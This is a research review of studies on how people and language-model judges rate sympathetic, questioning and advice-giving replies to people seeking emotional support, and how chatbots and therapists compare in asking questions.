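In *HEART*, language models were more drawn to stock sympathy than people were. GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged the same pairs using a rubric and agreed with the human verdict 78.7% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (79.5%). But when a model disagreed with people, it was more likely to favour a warm message that could have been a reply to anything, like "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

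If model judges lean towards generic warmth, replacing human raters with them would make training more favourable to sounding caring, even if the two agree on nearly four fifths of pairs. The lean is probably modest, because disagreements clustered in pairs where the human judges were themselves divided, and in these the models matched the human majority 61.3% of the time. But training can amplify a small, consistent lean on close calls. Using several models as judges wouldn't cancel it out, because the three families of models agreed with one another 86% of the time on average, more than they agreed with people.

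An older experiment linked apologies directly to ratings of empathy. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), people read Reddit posts on topics such as work, relationships and anxiety, with replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral, and rated how empathic each reply was from 1 to 5. In a regression on the words in the replies, "sorry" and "really sorry" were among the terms that predicted higher scores.

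In the same data, Mistral apologised the most of the three models but had the lowest average score, 3.74, compared with 4.04 for GPT-4 and 4.02 for Llama 2. Llama 2 used the most question marks and scored about as well as GPT-4. With more than 200 words, phrases and emojis in the regression, several would look significant by chance. The study also used single replies from models that are now several generations old, so it is mainly useful as early evidence that raters may respond to an apology when they judge empathy.

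### When asking counts as empathy

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people offer support by text to a language model that posed as someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. A model then scored each conversation on six behaviours. Encouraging elaboration, validating emotions and demonstrating understanding raised the score, while giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions lowered it. The researchers define encouraging elaboration as asking questions that prompt the other person to share more, so such questions raise the score.

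To see whether ordinary people agreed with this scoring, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 raters pairs of these conversations, with both in a pair about the same trouble, and asked which demonstrated better empathic communication. The scores ranged from about −11 to 12.

| Gap between the two scores | Raters who chose the higher-scoring conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% |
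| 10 points | 93% |

Across all 150 conversations, the ranking implied by people's choices correlated at 0.75 with the scores. So raters who weren't part of the conversation favoured supporters who did more of what the research recommends, such as asking questions and holding back advice. It therefore seems unlikely that outsiders simply dislike questions.

A preference for high scorers doesn't establish that raters like good questions. A supporter who asked good questions and one who validated feelings well could earn the same total, and a rater could favour high scorers purely for their kindness. The researchers checked whether the gap on any single behaviour predicted how often people and the model agreed, and none did. Comparing two conversations with equal totals, one strong on questions and the other on validation, would be far more informative.

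The raters in this experiment differed from those behind HH-RLHF in two ways that probably matter. They read whole conversations, about 11 messages long, so they could see what a question led to. They were also judging empathic communication, which may have made them think of a good listener, whereas raters asked to pick the more helpful response have reason to look for one that gives an answer.

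### Rating replies to one's own problem

The 2017 experiments by Huang, Yeomans and colleagues remain the best evidence that it matters who does the rating. Conversation partners liked people who asked follow-up questions, while outside readers preferred people who asked fewer questions. The other studies don't clearly fit this pattern. PRISM's raters marked down follow-up questions in conversations they had started themselves, and help-seekers on TalkLife gave fewer likes to exploratory replies. In Chatbot Arena, where people also judge answers to their own requests, asking made no clear difference. In Kumar's experiment, the raters who favoured question-askers were outsiders.

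None of these comparisons holds the conversation fixed and changes only who does the rating.

Users' ratings of their own conversations capture something that outside raters miss. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a large technology company used a chatbot for about four weeks for whatever they needed, from writing tasks to distressing situations. After each of 695 conversations, they rated every reply on seven dimensions of empathy, including interest, which covers curiosity and follow-up questions. By then, they knew whether a question had led to anything useful.

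The users particularly valued replies that showed an understanding of their point of view and fitted their circumstances. Their judgements were also highly individual. The researchers gave GPT-4o the transcripts of 672 conversations, with definitions of the seven dimensions, and asked it to predict, on a five-level scale, how empathic each user had found the chatbot. It was right 48.7% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the top level, which accounted for 47% of the conversations. Its predictions did track the users' ratings somewhat, with a correlation of 0.37. When users explained their ratings, they often mentioned expectations that they had never stated in the chat and that an outside rater therefore could not see.

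A single poor reply lowered a user's rating of the whole conversation considerably. If a poor question has the same effect, a chatbot is safer offering only condolences, which are less likely to go wrong.

Users who reward empathy may not be rewarding condolences, though. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same conversations and found that perceived empathy correlated with satisfaction at 0.64. That is a strong association, but the empathy rating averages over being understood and being asked as well as being comforted, and users pleased with the outcome may have rated everything generously. People also wanted much more empathy when dealing with a personal problem or a distressing situation than when learning a skill. Suh and colleagues found that people who habitually reframed their own troubles wanted less empathy for personal and work problems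 than others did.

Some users see advice as a form of care. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, participants counted helping as part of empathy, and one described sensing empathy in a chatbot's practical guidance. Someone who picks a reply with sleep tips over one that says "I'm so sorry" may therefore feel they chose the more caring reply. Because questionnaire labels such as "caring" and "helpful" don't reliably separate sympathy from advice, researchers have to look at what the replies contain.

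Questionnaires can also leave out understanding. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with an AI or a human partner for about 12 exchanges, then rated the partner on separate scales for emotional support, lack of judgement, confidentiality and quality of advice. A partner who asked the right question would get credit for it only indirectly, for instance by giving better advice.

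### Varying sympathy and questions separately

In the most direct test, researchers would write four replies to the same message: one with sympathy and a question, one with only sympathy, one with only a question, and one with neither. All four would give the same advice and be about the same length. Raters' choices would show how much they value sympathy and questions separately, and whether they like a question more when it follows sympathy. None of the experiments described so far did this. They compared replies that differed in many ways, or scored sympathy and questions together.

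*Health Inquiry with AI* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 48 people in mainland China read scenarios about a health problem, imagined themselves as the character, and discussed the problem with a chatbot. The experimenters switched the chatbot's verbal expressions of empathy on and off, and separately did the same for visual ones, across general, sensitive and mental-health topics. Participants then rated the chatbot on measures such as empathy, trust and satisfaction. To test whether raters reward sounding caring over understanding the user's situation, the design would also need to vary whether the chatbot asks questions.

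It would need two further changes. First, participants would have to bring problems of their own. People acting out a scenario know only what is on the card, so they can't discover halfway through that the chatbot has misjudged their manager, and a question can't bring out anything they haven't just read. Second, the replies with a question would need a second turn that uses the answer.

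## Studies that compare what is rated well with what is judged good

Raters' choices show which replies people like. To learn whether those replies also do people good, researchers have to judge the same replies or conversations by a second standard, such as expert opinion or how people feel a week later. The few studies that do something like this find some gaps between the standards. But the clearest gap is for replies that agree too readily with the user, and none of these studies measures whether raters undervalue replies that ask questions.

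### Soothing, reframing and taking sides

Chi and colleagues took 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models scored the replies for nine behaviours, which a factor analysis sorted into three groups.

| Group | Behaviours |
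|---|---|
| Soothing | Validating feelings, calming the person down, affirming their worth |
| Reframing | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, gently disputing a moral judgement |
| Endorsing | Agreeing about who is to blame, treating the user's guesses as fact, raising the emotional temperature |

A reply can sound supportive by soothing the person who can't sleep ("Anyone would be worn out after a month of this") or by endorsing a suspicion that nobody has checked ("Your partner clearly doesn't respect you"). The friend and therapist personas both soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more and reframed slightly less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more.

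Ninety-four US adults each read one of 30 posts with its three replies and rated how helpful each reply was from 0 to 4. The average ratings were 2.87 for the friend reply, 2.78 for the therapist reply and 2.73 for the default reply. Chi and colleagues conclude that ratings can miss differences in substance, because replies that differ in this way can look equally helpful.

Raters might like or dislike replies that treat a user's guess as fact, even though the two personas' average ratings were nearly tied. Across the full set of replies, the friend did this only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist. Even if raters took half a point off every such reply, the friend's average would fall by only about 0.07 relative to the therapist's, which is within the study's margin of error. The 90 replies weren't a random sample, so the gap between the personas may have been different among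 them.

Lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsement that both clinically trained raters saw, but this estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75% from 30 cases. Lay raters caught 67% of the reframing, which is not clearly better. The trained raters themselves often disagreed about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing. Endorsement seems hard for anyone to spot, and lay raters are probably worse at it than trained raters.

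None of the nine codes covers exploratory questions. Adding "What goes through your mind when you can't sleep?" to a reply would leave its scores about the same. The closest match in the coding instructions is an example of mild reframing, a question about whether there might be other reasons for someone's behaviour, but it is more of a hint than an enquiry. The study therefore can't show whether raters give questions too much or too little credit. It also covers only first replies, so nobody could see what a question led to.

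The therapist chatbot's extra reframing also doesn't show that it understood people better. "Perhaps your partner is trying to cheer you up" is as much a guess as "Your partner clearly doesn't respect you." The chatbot would have to ask about the partner to know which is closer to the truth.

### What help-seekers reward

On 7 Cups, a peer-support website, people in distress chat with volunteers who have had 30 to 60 minutes of training, and can rate the chat from 1 to 5 afterwards. In *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform*, Shah, Holt and colleagues (2022) labelled 14,797 of the volunteers' messages, mostly with codes from motivational interviewing manuals. They trained language models on these labels and used them to label the messages in 63,012 rated chats. They then estimated how the odds of a good rating, defined as a 4 or 5, changed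 with each extra message of a given kind.

| What the volunteer does | Change in odds of a good rating, per message | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms | +3.7% | Yes |
| Reflects | +3.5% | Yes |
| Persuades, with permission | +1.9% | Yes |
| Gives an order | +1.9% | No |
| Sympathises ("support") | +1.3% | No |
| Asks a closed question | +1.2% | No |
| Asks an open question | 0% | No |
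| Makes an inappropriate remark | −8.3% | Yes |

These users rated their own conversations, and reflections were associated with good ratings more reliably than sympathy was. About 79% of the chats got a good rating, and ten more reflections would raise that to about 84% if nothing else changed. This is some evidence that users don't simply reward whoever sounds kindest.

However, users didn't reward open questions, which are highly valued in MI. Labelling errors can't easily explain this, because the program recognised open questions better than anything else. It scored 0.94 on them, compared with 0.75 for sympathy and 0.69 for reflections, on a scale where 1 means no misses or false alarms.

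Shah and colleagues usefully adjusted for how generously each person had rated earlier chats, but they used raw message counts without adjusting for chat length. People tend to leave chats they dislike, so chats with more messages of any kind may get higher ratings, making all the figures somewhat too high. The true association for open questions could therefore be slightly negative rather than zero. The coding is also loose in places. "Life is hard" counted as a reflection, and "May I ask what decisions do you feel bad about?" went into a separate category for seeking collaboration, which also had no association with ratings.

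On TalkLife, strong emotional reactions and strong interpretations both drew more likes, while strong explorations drew fewer likes but more replies. Users therefore liked statements, including statements of understanding, more than questions, but they didn't favour sympathy over understanding as such.

Someone may answer a question out of politeness or to correct a misunderstanding, so a reply doesn't show that they benefited. But it does give the helper more information, which a like does not.

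Human helpers don't necessarily follow the feedback they get. Emotional reactions on TalkLife fell by 36% over three years even though people liked them, and volunteers who stayed on 7 Cups for at least a year came to use fewer reflections. Preference training ties a model's responses to ratings much more closely.

### A quality label that no user gave

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, aimed to relate a therapist's behaviour to "user-perceived quality". They trained a classifier to tell high-quality motivational interviewing dialogues from low-quality ones, then measured how much each feature of the therapist's language contributed to its classifications. Advice without permission was by far the strongest sign of low quality, with an importance score of 5.5. Complex reflections (1.9) and simple reflections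 (1.7) were signs of high quality. The dialogues were labelled for open and closed questions, but none of the 17 features the researchers kept measured questions.

This is weak evidence that users dislike unrequested advice, because the quality labels didn't come from users. The dialogues come from AnnoMI, which its creators describe in *PhilHumans* (2024) as a collection of transcripts of professionally produced demonstration videos. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) reports that actors played the parts and that the labels for high and low quality came from each video's title and description. A video made to demonstrate bad motivational interviewing (MI) will naturally show a counsellor giving unwanted advice, so the result mostly confirms that the video makers knew the rules of MI.

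Of AnnoMI's 133 dialogues, 110 showed good MI. To balance good and bad examples, Huang, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 write more dialogues, bringing the total to 598. Most of the new ones presumably showed bad MI, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell GPT-4's prose from transcribed speech. That might be why the use of "a" and "the" ranked third in importance and apostrophes fourth. If so, it would also undermine the study's main comparison, in which the classifier judged 53% of the therapists' replies to be high quality but only 38% of GPT-4's.

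On 7 Cups, where users themselves gave the ratings, orders such as "You need to go somewhere else" did not detectably lower them. However, the program recognised orders poorly, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect. Experts in motivational interviewing have reasons for discouraging unrequested advice, but it isn't clear that the people who receive it rate it badly.

### Two weights for each behaviour

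To find out whether raters reward the wrong things, researchers could estimate two weights for each behaviour: how much it sways raters, and how much it helps. The steps would be:

1. Code every reply for sympathy, exploratory questions, reflections and advice, and record its length.
2. Show raters pairs of replies and estimate each behaviour's rating weight, w, from their choices.
3. Give people in distress one kind of reply or another, measure how they are doing some time later, and estimate each behaviour's outcome weight, v.
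4. Compare the two sets of weights.

For the ratings, the Bradley–Terry formula will do, with each reply's reward equal to the sum of the weights of the behaviours it contains. For the outcomes, an ordinary regression is enough:

improvement = v₀ + v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …

The x's record which behaviours the person received, and v₀ is the average improvement of people who received none of them.

Suppose researchers run the four-reply test described earlier, keeping advice and length equal, and also measure distress a week later. The numbers below are invented.

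| Version | Raters who prefer it to plain advice | Fall in distress a week later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | – | 3.0 |
| With sympathy | 62% | 3.2 |
| With a question | 45% | 4.4 |
| With both | 57% | 4.6 |

The rating weight of a feature is the log of its odds of winning. Sympathy wins 62% of the time, so its weight is ln(0.62/0.38) = +0.49. A question wins 45% of the time, so its weight is ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. The outcome weights are +0.2 points for sympathy and +1.4 points for a question. Based on the rating weights, if raters had to choose between the version with only sympathy and the version with only a question, about 67% would pick sympathy, although the question leaves people 1.2 points better off than sympathy does.

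The two kinds of weight are in different units, so we can't subtract one from the other, but we can compare their signs and relative sizes. In this example, raters mark down questions, which help, and reward sympathy, which does very little. The same ratings would have been sensible if the follow-up scores had shown that sympathy helped and questions did very little. Advice should have both weights too, since raters might overvalue it more than they overvalue sympathy.

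Experts' judgements could replace the outcomes in step 3 and would be much quicker to collect, but they would show only whether raters agree with experts. Researchers could also ask people where they would go for help, which can differ from what they rate highly. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers from language models above those from therapists, but strongly preferred to seek help from a human therapist.

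### The nearest existing data

ESConv, the dataset introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), has most of the data needed for this comparison, with coded behaviours, ratings and an immediate outcome for the same conversations. Crowdworkers discussed a problem of their own, usually a current one, with trained peers. The peers labelled each of their own messages with a strategy, such as a question, a reflection of feelings, reassurance or a suggestion. The help-seekers gave one to five stars after every two messages they received, and rated the intensity of their emotion before and after the conversation.

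Comparing the stars for different strategies without accounting for timing would be misleading. The average rating rose from 4.03 in the first third of a conversation to 4.44 in the last, and the peers mostly asked questions early and made suggestions later. Questions could therefore get fewer stars than suggestions even if the help-seekers valued them equally.

The outcome data are harder to use. Liu and colleagues wanted good examples for training chatbots, so they generally kept a conversation only if the help-seeker's emotion had become less intense. They kept 1,053 of 2,472 conversations, and the discarded ones include many of the failures that an outcome analysis needs. They also suspected that some help-seekers had read the intensity scale backwards, so they revised the scores in about 120 conversations, using the star ratings as part of the evidence. This was reasonable for their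 purpose, but it means that ratings and outcomes agree partly because the ratings were used to correct the outcomes.

In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the emotion in each message of a later version of ESConv, which has 1,300 conversations. They then measured how often the help-seeker's distress fell from one message to the next, depending on what the supporter did in between.

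| What the supporter did | How often distress fell in the next message |
|---|---|
| Made a suggestion | 48% |
| Affirmed or reassured | 45% |
| Reflected feelings | 39% |
| Asked a question | 30% |

Questions come last, but that is almost inevitable with this measure. People asked "What happened?" will describe what happened, which is probably upsetting, while those who have just been encouraged may say thank you, which the researchers' scale counts as low distress. Timing also affects the ranking, because distress eased mainly in the second half of the conversations, when suggestions were more common. The choice of strategy accounted for only about 2% of the change in distress.

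### Randomised replies and a later follow-up

Outcome weights estimated from existing conversations aren't trustworthy because helpers adjust to the person, as therapists do with reflections. This adjustment can make a helpful behaviour look harmful. Suppose a question adds 1.4 points to everyone's improvement, as in the invented example. Without a question, people with mild problems improve by 4.5 points and people with severe problems by 1.5. A sensible helper asks a question in 80 out of 100 severe cases but only 20 out of 100 mild ones.

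| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a question | 20 people, 5.9 points | 80 people, 2.9 points | 3.5 |
| Not asked | 80 people, 4.5 points | 20 people, 1.5 points | 3.9 |

Questions appear to do harm, although they helped everyone who got one. Researchers can adjust for severity if they have measured it well, but helpers also respond to signs of severity that no questionnaire records. If researchers assign questions at random, severity will be about the same in people who get a question and people who don't, even where it wasn't measured.

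A sentence of sympathy makes a reply longer, so raters who like long replies will seem to like sympathy. When Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, the friend and therapist personas no longer differed reliably in soothing, while the difference in endorsement grew. The researchers could keep the versions equally long, as in the example. But real training rewards whole replies, including their length, so they should also estimate the weights while letting length vary.

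Advice can distort the results in a similar way. If the replies with questions contain less advice, raters may mark them down for that rather than for the questions. Randomising advice along with sympathy and questions would give eight versions instead of four, and would also show whether raters accept a question more readily when it comes with some advice.

The chatbot should keep to its assigned habit for the whole conversation, because a stray question in an otherwise unchanged conversation would test very little. (It should still ask about safety when someone mentions suicide, whichever group they are in.)

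Participants should be people who want to talk to a chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that the benefit depended on choice, so a trial that pushed reluctant people into chatting might underestimate the benefit of every version. Researchers can let people choose the chatbot and randomise only how it replies. They may also need to recruit people with a problem on their mind. The same paper includes a four-week trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, in which participants sought emotional support in only about 10% of conversations when they could talk about anything, compared with 43% when the researchers assigned personal topics.

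Simulated clients would be cheaper, but for now they are poor substitutes, because they tend to recover whatever the counsellor does and so can't show which replies work. Gong and colleagues examined eight collections of model-written counselling dialogues. In all eight, the client's next emotional state depended less on the emotion in the counsellor's message than it did in ESConv. Telling the models to make clients more responsive barely helped.

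*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) shows that it is feasible to follow real people for weeks. Participants had one session with a chatbot that tried to change how they thought about a breakup, while a control group only completed assessments. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 in the control group. About three quarters of the chatbot group's improvement would probably have happened anyway, but without a control group all of it would have seemed to come from the chatbot.

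A trial of single behaviours would have to be much bigger. The whole breakup session made a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation after a month, and adding questions to a conversation would presumably do less. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, a trial would need about 3,100 people to complete the follow-up. That is a large number for a university laboratory but a small one for a company with millions of users.

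*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, and measured both the appeal of this caring manner and its later effects. It did this with steering vectors, which strengthen or weaken a trait by adjusting a model's internal activity. Relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood at first, but the lift shrank with repeated conversations and brought no lasting benefit to wellbeing. So people can enjoy a manner that has little or no effect on their long-term wellbeing. However, seeking a relationship goes well beyond saying "I'm so sorry", and the experiment didn't separately vary whether the chatbot asked about the person's situation.

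## What models say to people who want support

How often a language model asks questions depends heavily on its instructions. When researchers ask for a single supportive reply, most models restate the problem, say that the person's feelings make sense and give advice, but few ask questions. A model told to act as a counsellor for a whole conversation may ask a question in almost every turn. Studies that give models different instructions can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether chatbots ask too few questions or too many.

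### Chatbots and therapists answering the same messages

For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote five or six messages from each of two fictional clients. One client is torn between a girlfriend and the family's wishes. The other describes depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. On 1 May 2024 the researchers sent the messages to seven chatbots: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, the companion apps Replika and Pi, and the character platforms Character.ai and Chai. Seventeen licensed therapists typed answers to the same messages. Two raters labelled every answer with codes from the Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions, a catalogue of techniques from several schools of therapy.

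| What the helper does | Therapists (average count) | Chatbots (average count) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Makes a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 | Yes |
| Teaches about psychology | 2.4 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Affirms something positive | 0.8 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Reassures | 0.2 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Sympathises | 2.1 | 3.3 | No |
| Names the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 | No |

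The chatbots asked for detail about half as often as the therapists and made more than twice as many suggestions. They also gave more reassurance, but the difference in sympathy could be due to chance, with only seven chatbots in the comparison. Giving advice therefore separates the two groups more clearly than expressing sympathy does.

The chatbots also wrote 3.6 times as many words, an average of 1,415 compared with 393. Longer answers have more room for every kind of remark, so length may explain some of the extra suggestions and reassurance, but it can't explain the missing questions.

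The therapists also read the transcripts from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which was which. They liked how the chatbots validated and reflected feelings, but most thought they asked too few questions. One remarked that nobody had found out whether the client had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Pi had still told the client it was unfortunate that she had reacted with "anger and threats", which another therapist considered unfair without more information. When the second client mentioned suicide, the therapists wanted direct questions about a plan, the means and earlier attempts, but found few in the transcripts.

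Scholich and colleagues fixed the client's messages in advance, so the client never answered the helpers' questions. The experiment therefore measures how readily each helper asked questions, but not whether a chatbot would have used the answers well.

### The standard single reply

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied how models write supportive replies. They marked each phrase with one of ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validating and giving advice. In their first study, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and freelancers with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support.

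Nearly every model reply paraphrased the post (97–100%), and most validated the person's feelings (90–96%) and gave advice (89–99%). Questions meant to improve understanding appeared in 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 10.9% of Llama 3.1's and 0.9% of Qwen2.5's. The freelancers paraphrased in 91% of their replies and gave advice in 89%, almost as often as the models. In a second study, with 1,000 posts and newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave advice in only about 55% of their replies but still nearly always paraphrased the post and validated feelings.

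The models also used the tactics in much the same order. Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote this order as a pattern, which begins:

`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+`

X is an expression of the helper's own feeling ("I'm so sorry"), P a paraphrase, V a validation, E an encouraging remark about the person, A advice and I information. A question mark makes an element optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the tactics in the brackets, in any order. For the person who hasn't been able to sleep since changing teams, the template would produce something like "I'm sorry. The move has cost you a month of sleep, and anyone would be worn out. Try keeping a fixed bedtime." Longer versions add further rounds of comfort and advice, but no version includes a question. Together, the versions match 83–90% of the model replies and only 40% of the human ones in the first study, and 60–83% and 6% in the second.

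Replies that follow this pattern always include a paraphrase or validation, and sometimes a condolence. A paraphrase is evidence that the model took in the message, so a typical reply does more than sound kind. But the model gives advice before the person can say whether the paraphrase was right.

Admittedly, the set-up didn't encourage questions. The researchers asked for a single reply of no more than 150 words, and someone who posts on Reddit may never come back to answer.

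Raters in the first study scored the three models between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and the freelancers 3.71. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people judged supportive replies about verbal harassment, and also rated models above human experts for validating emotions, encouraging action and taking the other person's perspective. The perspective-taking rating is weak evidence of understanding, because outside raters can't check whether a reply has the person's perspective right.

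An earlier study found that models expressed more sympathy without asking fewer questions. In *Harnessing Large Language Models' Empathetic Response Generation Capabilities*, Loh and Raamkumar (2023) had five models answer the opening messages of 2,545 conversations in which crowdworkers had described an emotional experience. A program trained on the EPITOME data checked each reply for the three empathy mechanisms.

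| Who replied | Emotional reaction | Interpretation | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 14% | 60% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 62% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 41% | 82% | 27% |
| Falcon-7B | 55% | 27% | 42% |
| PaLM 2 | 59% | 22% | 53% |
| Vicuna-T5 | 68% | 61% | 37% |

The models' odds of expressing an emotional reaction were about three times those of a baseline that combined the crowdworkers with an older program. Overall, the models' rate of exploration did not differ reliably from the baseline's, though they explored slightly more when the message was negative. GPT-4 explored in 27% of its replies in Loh and Raamkumar's study, while GPT-4 Turbo asked questions in 6% of its replies in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues. The two studies coded replies differently and also gave the models different instructions. Loh and Raamkumar told the models to continue a conversation and listen.

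Recent models still write long replies full of advice. *Please Reach Out* (2026) examined eight models' replies to people who disclosed a mental health problem. The replies averaged 358 words, with model averages ranging from 145 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 808 for Gemma 3 12B, and often included bulleted lists of suggestions. In 23.5% of replies, the model attempted a diagnosis, which human helpers should not do under mental health first-aid guidelines.

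The most worrying gap between expressing sympathy and asking questions appears in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025). The model it tested almost always expressed empathy, whatever the person disclosed. But the more signs of suicide risk a conversation contained, the less likely the model was to invite the person to keep talking. It was much more likely to recommend a specific service after someone disclosed a past attempt than after they expressed hopelessness, so it may have been referring people elsewhere at the point where a professional would start asking questions.

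### GPT-4 as a therapist in 2024

In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied four models that newer ones have long since replaced. They told each model to act as a professional therapist, then had it write replies within existing therapy transcripts and talk to simulated clients. A program labelled the therapist's remarks with 13 techniques. The researchers then compared the models with human counsellors in 259 motivational interviewing (MI) sessions, some good and some bad. The figures below are percentage points above or below the average human counsellor, and a dash means the paper doesn't report a difference.

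| Technique | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | +31.9 | +23.1 | +19.9 | +8.5 |
| Telling clients their reaction is normal | +24.9 | +13.5 | – | +4.4 |
| Reflecting emotions | +3.4 | +7.9 | +4.4 | +4.0 |
| Asking about experiences | −14.2 | −12.9 | – | −3.2 |
| Asking about emotions | −9.5 | −9.8 | −2.8 | – |

GPT-4 offered solutions 27.3 points more often than even the bad counsellors did. Right after a client expressed a negative emotion, when a good counsellor would tend to reflect it, GPT-4 was still 18.1 points above average on problem-solving. Yet it also reflected more than people did, so it resembled neither the good counsellors nor the bad ones very closely. (The labelling program scored only 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the small differences in the table deserve little weight.)

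### Counsellors that ask too much

Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem in their paper *CAMI*. They built a counselling system, also called CAMI, that estimates how ready a client is to change, searches a list of possible motives for changing, and chooses a motivational interviewing (MI) technique for each reply. They compared it with simpler systems, including a model whose prompt only described MI. Each system held 190 sessions with simulated clients.

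| Counsellor | Reflections per question | Share of questions that were open |
|---|---|---|
| People, good sessions | 1.28 | 52% |
| People, bad sessions | 0.34 | 16% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.18 | 92% |
| GPT-4o, CAMI | 0.56 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain prompt | 0.34 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, CAMI | 1.11 | 84% |

GPT-4o with the plain prompt asked more than five questions for every reflection. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the model counsellors asked a question in almost every reply, as if to keep the session going. Experts who reviewed CAMI's sessions also complained that it asked too many questions.

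These questions uncovered surprisingly little. Each simulated client had a motive that could persuade them to change, such as money or family. Yang and colleagues scored how close the counsellor's topics came to that motive, from 0 for an exact match to 3 for an unrelated subject. GPT-4o with the plain prompt averaged 2.62. In the 30 sessions where the client's motive was economic, GPT-4o motivated none of the clients, while CAMI motivated the client in 23%. The clients were simulations and another model did the scoring, but the result illustrates how a chatbot can ask open questions all session and still miss what matters to the person.

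An exercise-coaching chatbot built on GPT-4 in 2024 showed a similar tendency. Trained motivational interviewing (MI) coders classed 33% of its coded behaviours as questions and 31% as giving information, and they thought it used too few reflections. It also tended to answer a client's change talk with encouragement or advice instead of drawing out more.

Models can also ask questions without exploring the answers. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) analysed research interviews led by an AI system. Acknowledgments and restatements made up 34.1% of the system's turns. More than half of its turns contained a question, but only 4.9% probed an answer more deeply. In 28.7% of the turns with questions, it asked two or more at once, against its instructions, and participants often answered only the first. Research interviews aren't emotional support, but counting this system's questions would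 have overstated how much it explored participants' answers.

The newest models in these comparisons show both tendencies. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra a therapist's instructions and sorted the models' remarks into ten "moves". Five psychologists had tested the categories on transcripts, and the program that did the sorting agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Each model wrote the therapist's next turn at successive points in transcripts of real sessions, and separately led whole sessions with a simulated patient.

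When the models continued a human therapist's session, they used inquiry more than any other move and more than the therapists had. In some cases, the patient had already given enough detail and the therapist moved on to something practical, but the model kept probing. GLM 5.2 came closest to the human pattern. When the models led the sessions themselves, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of inquiry fell by nearly half and its rate of "shared understanding" tripled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in the same direction.

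That change is hard to interpret because "shared understanding" covers reflecting, paraphrasing, validating and normalising. A careful reflection and a stock "that makes sense" both count. The human sessions were also spoken, so the therapists could learn from tone of voice what a model reading text might have to ask about.

### A test in which models reflect more than a psychiatrist

For their 2026 MITI benchmark, Jha and colleagues refined a detailed motivational interviewing prompt over several rounds and gave it to ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. On 96 practice transcripts, none of the models persuaded without permission or confronted the client. The best three then took the psychiatrist's place in transcripts of 34 real sessions about alcohol and drug use. They made between 2.8 and 8.7 reflections per question, compared with the psychiatrist's 1.2, and at least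 96% of their reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's.

The models did better than the psychiatrist by MITI's thresholds. The once-per-turn counting rule and the models' longer replies explain part of this, but the fixed transcripts also gave the models an advantage. In one session, a client described coming home in the morning to find his father drunk. The psychiatrist asked whether the client had wanted to drink like that too, and the client said he didn't smoke or drink until he graduated. At the same point, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered a reflection on how disturbing the image must be. In its next turn, it praised the client's "very conscious choice" to live differently from his father, which it knew about only because the psychiatrist had asked.

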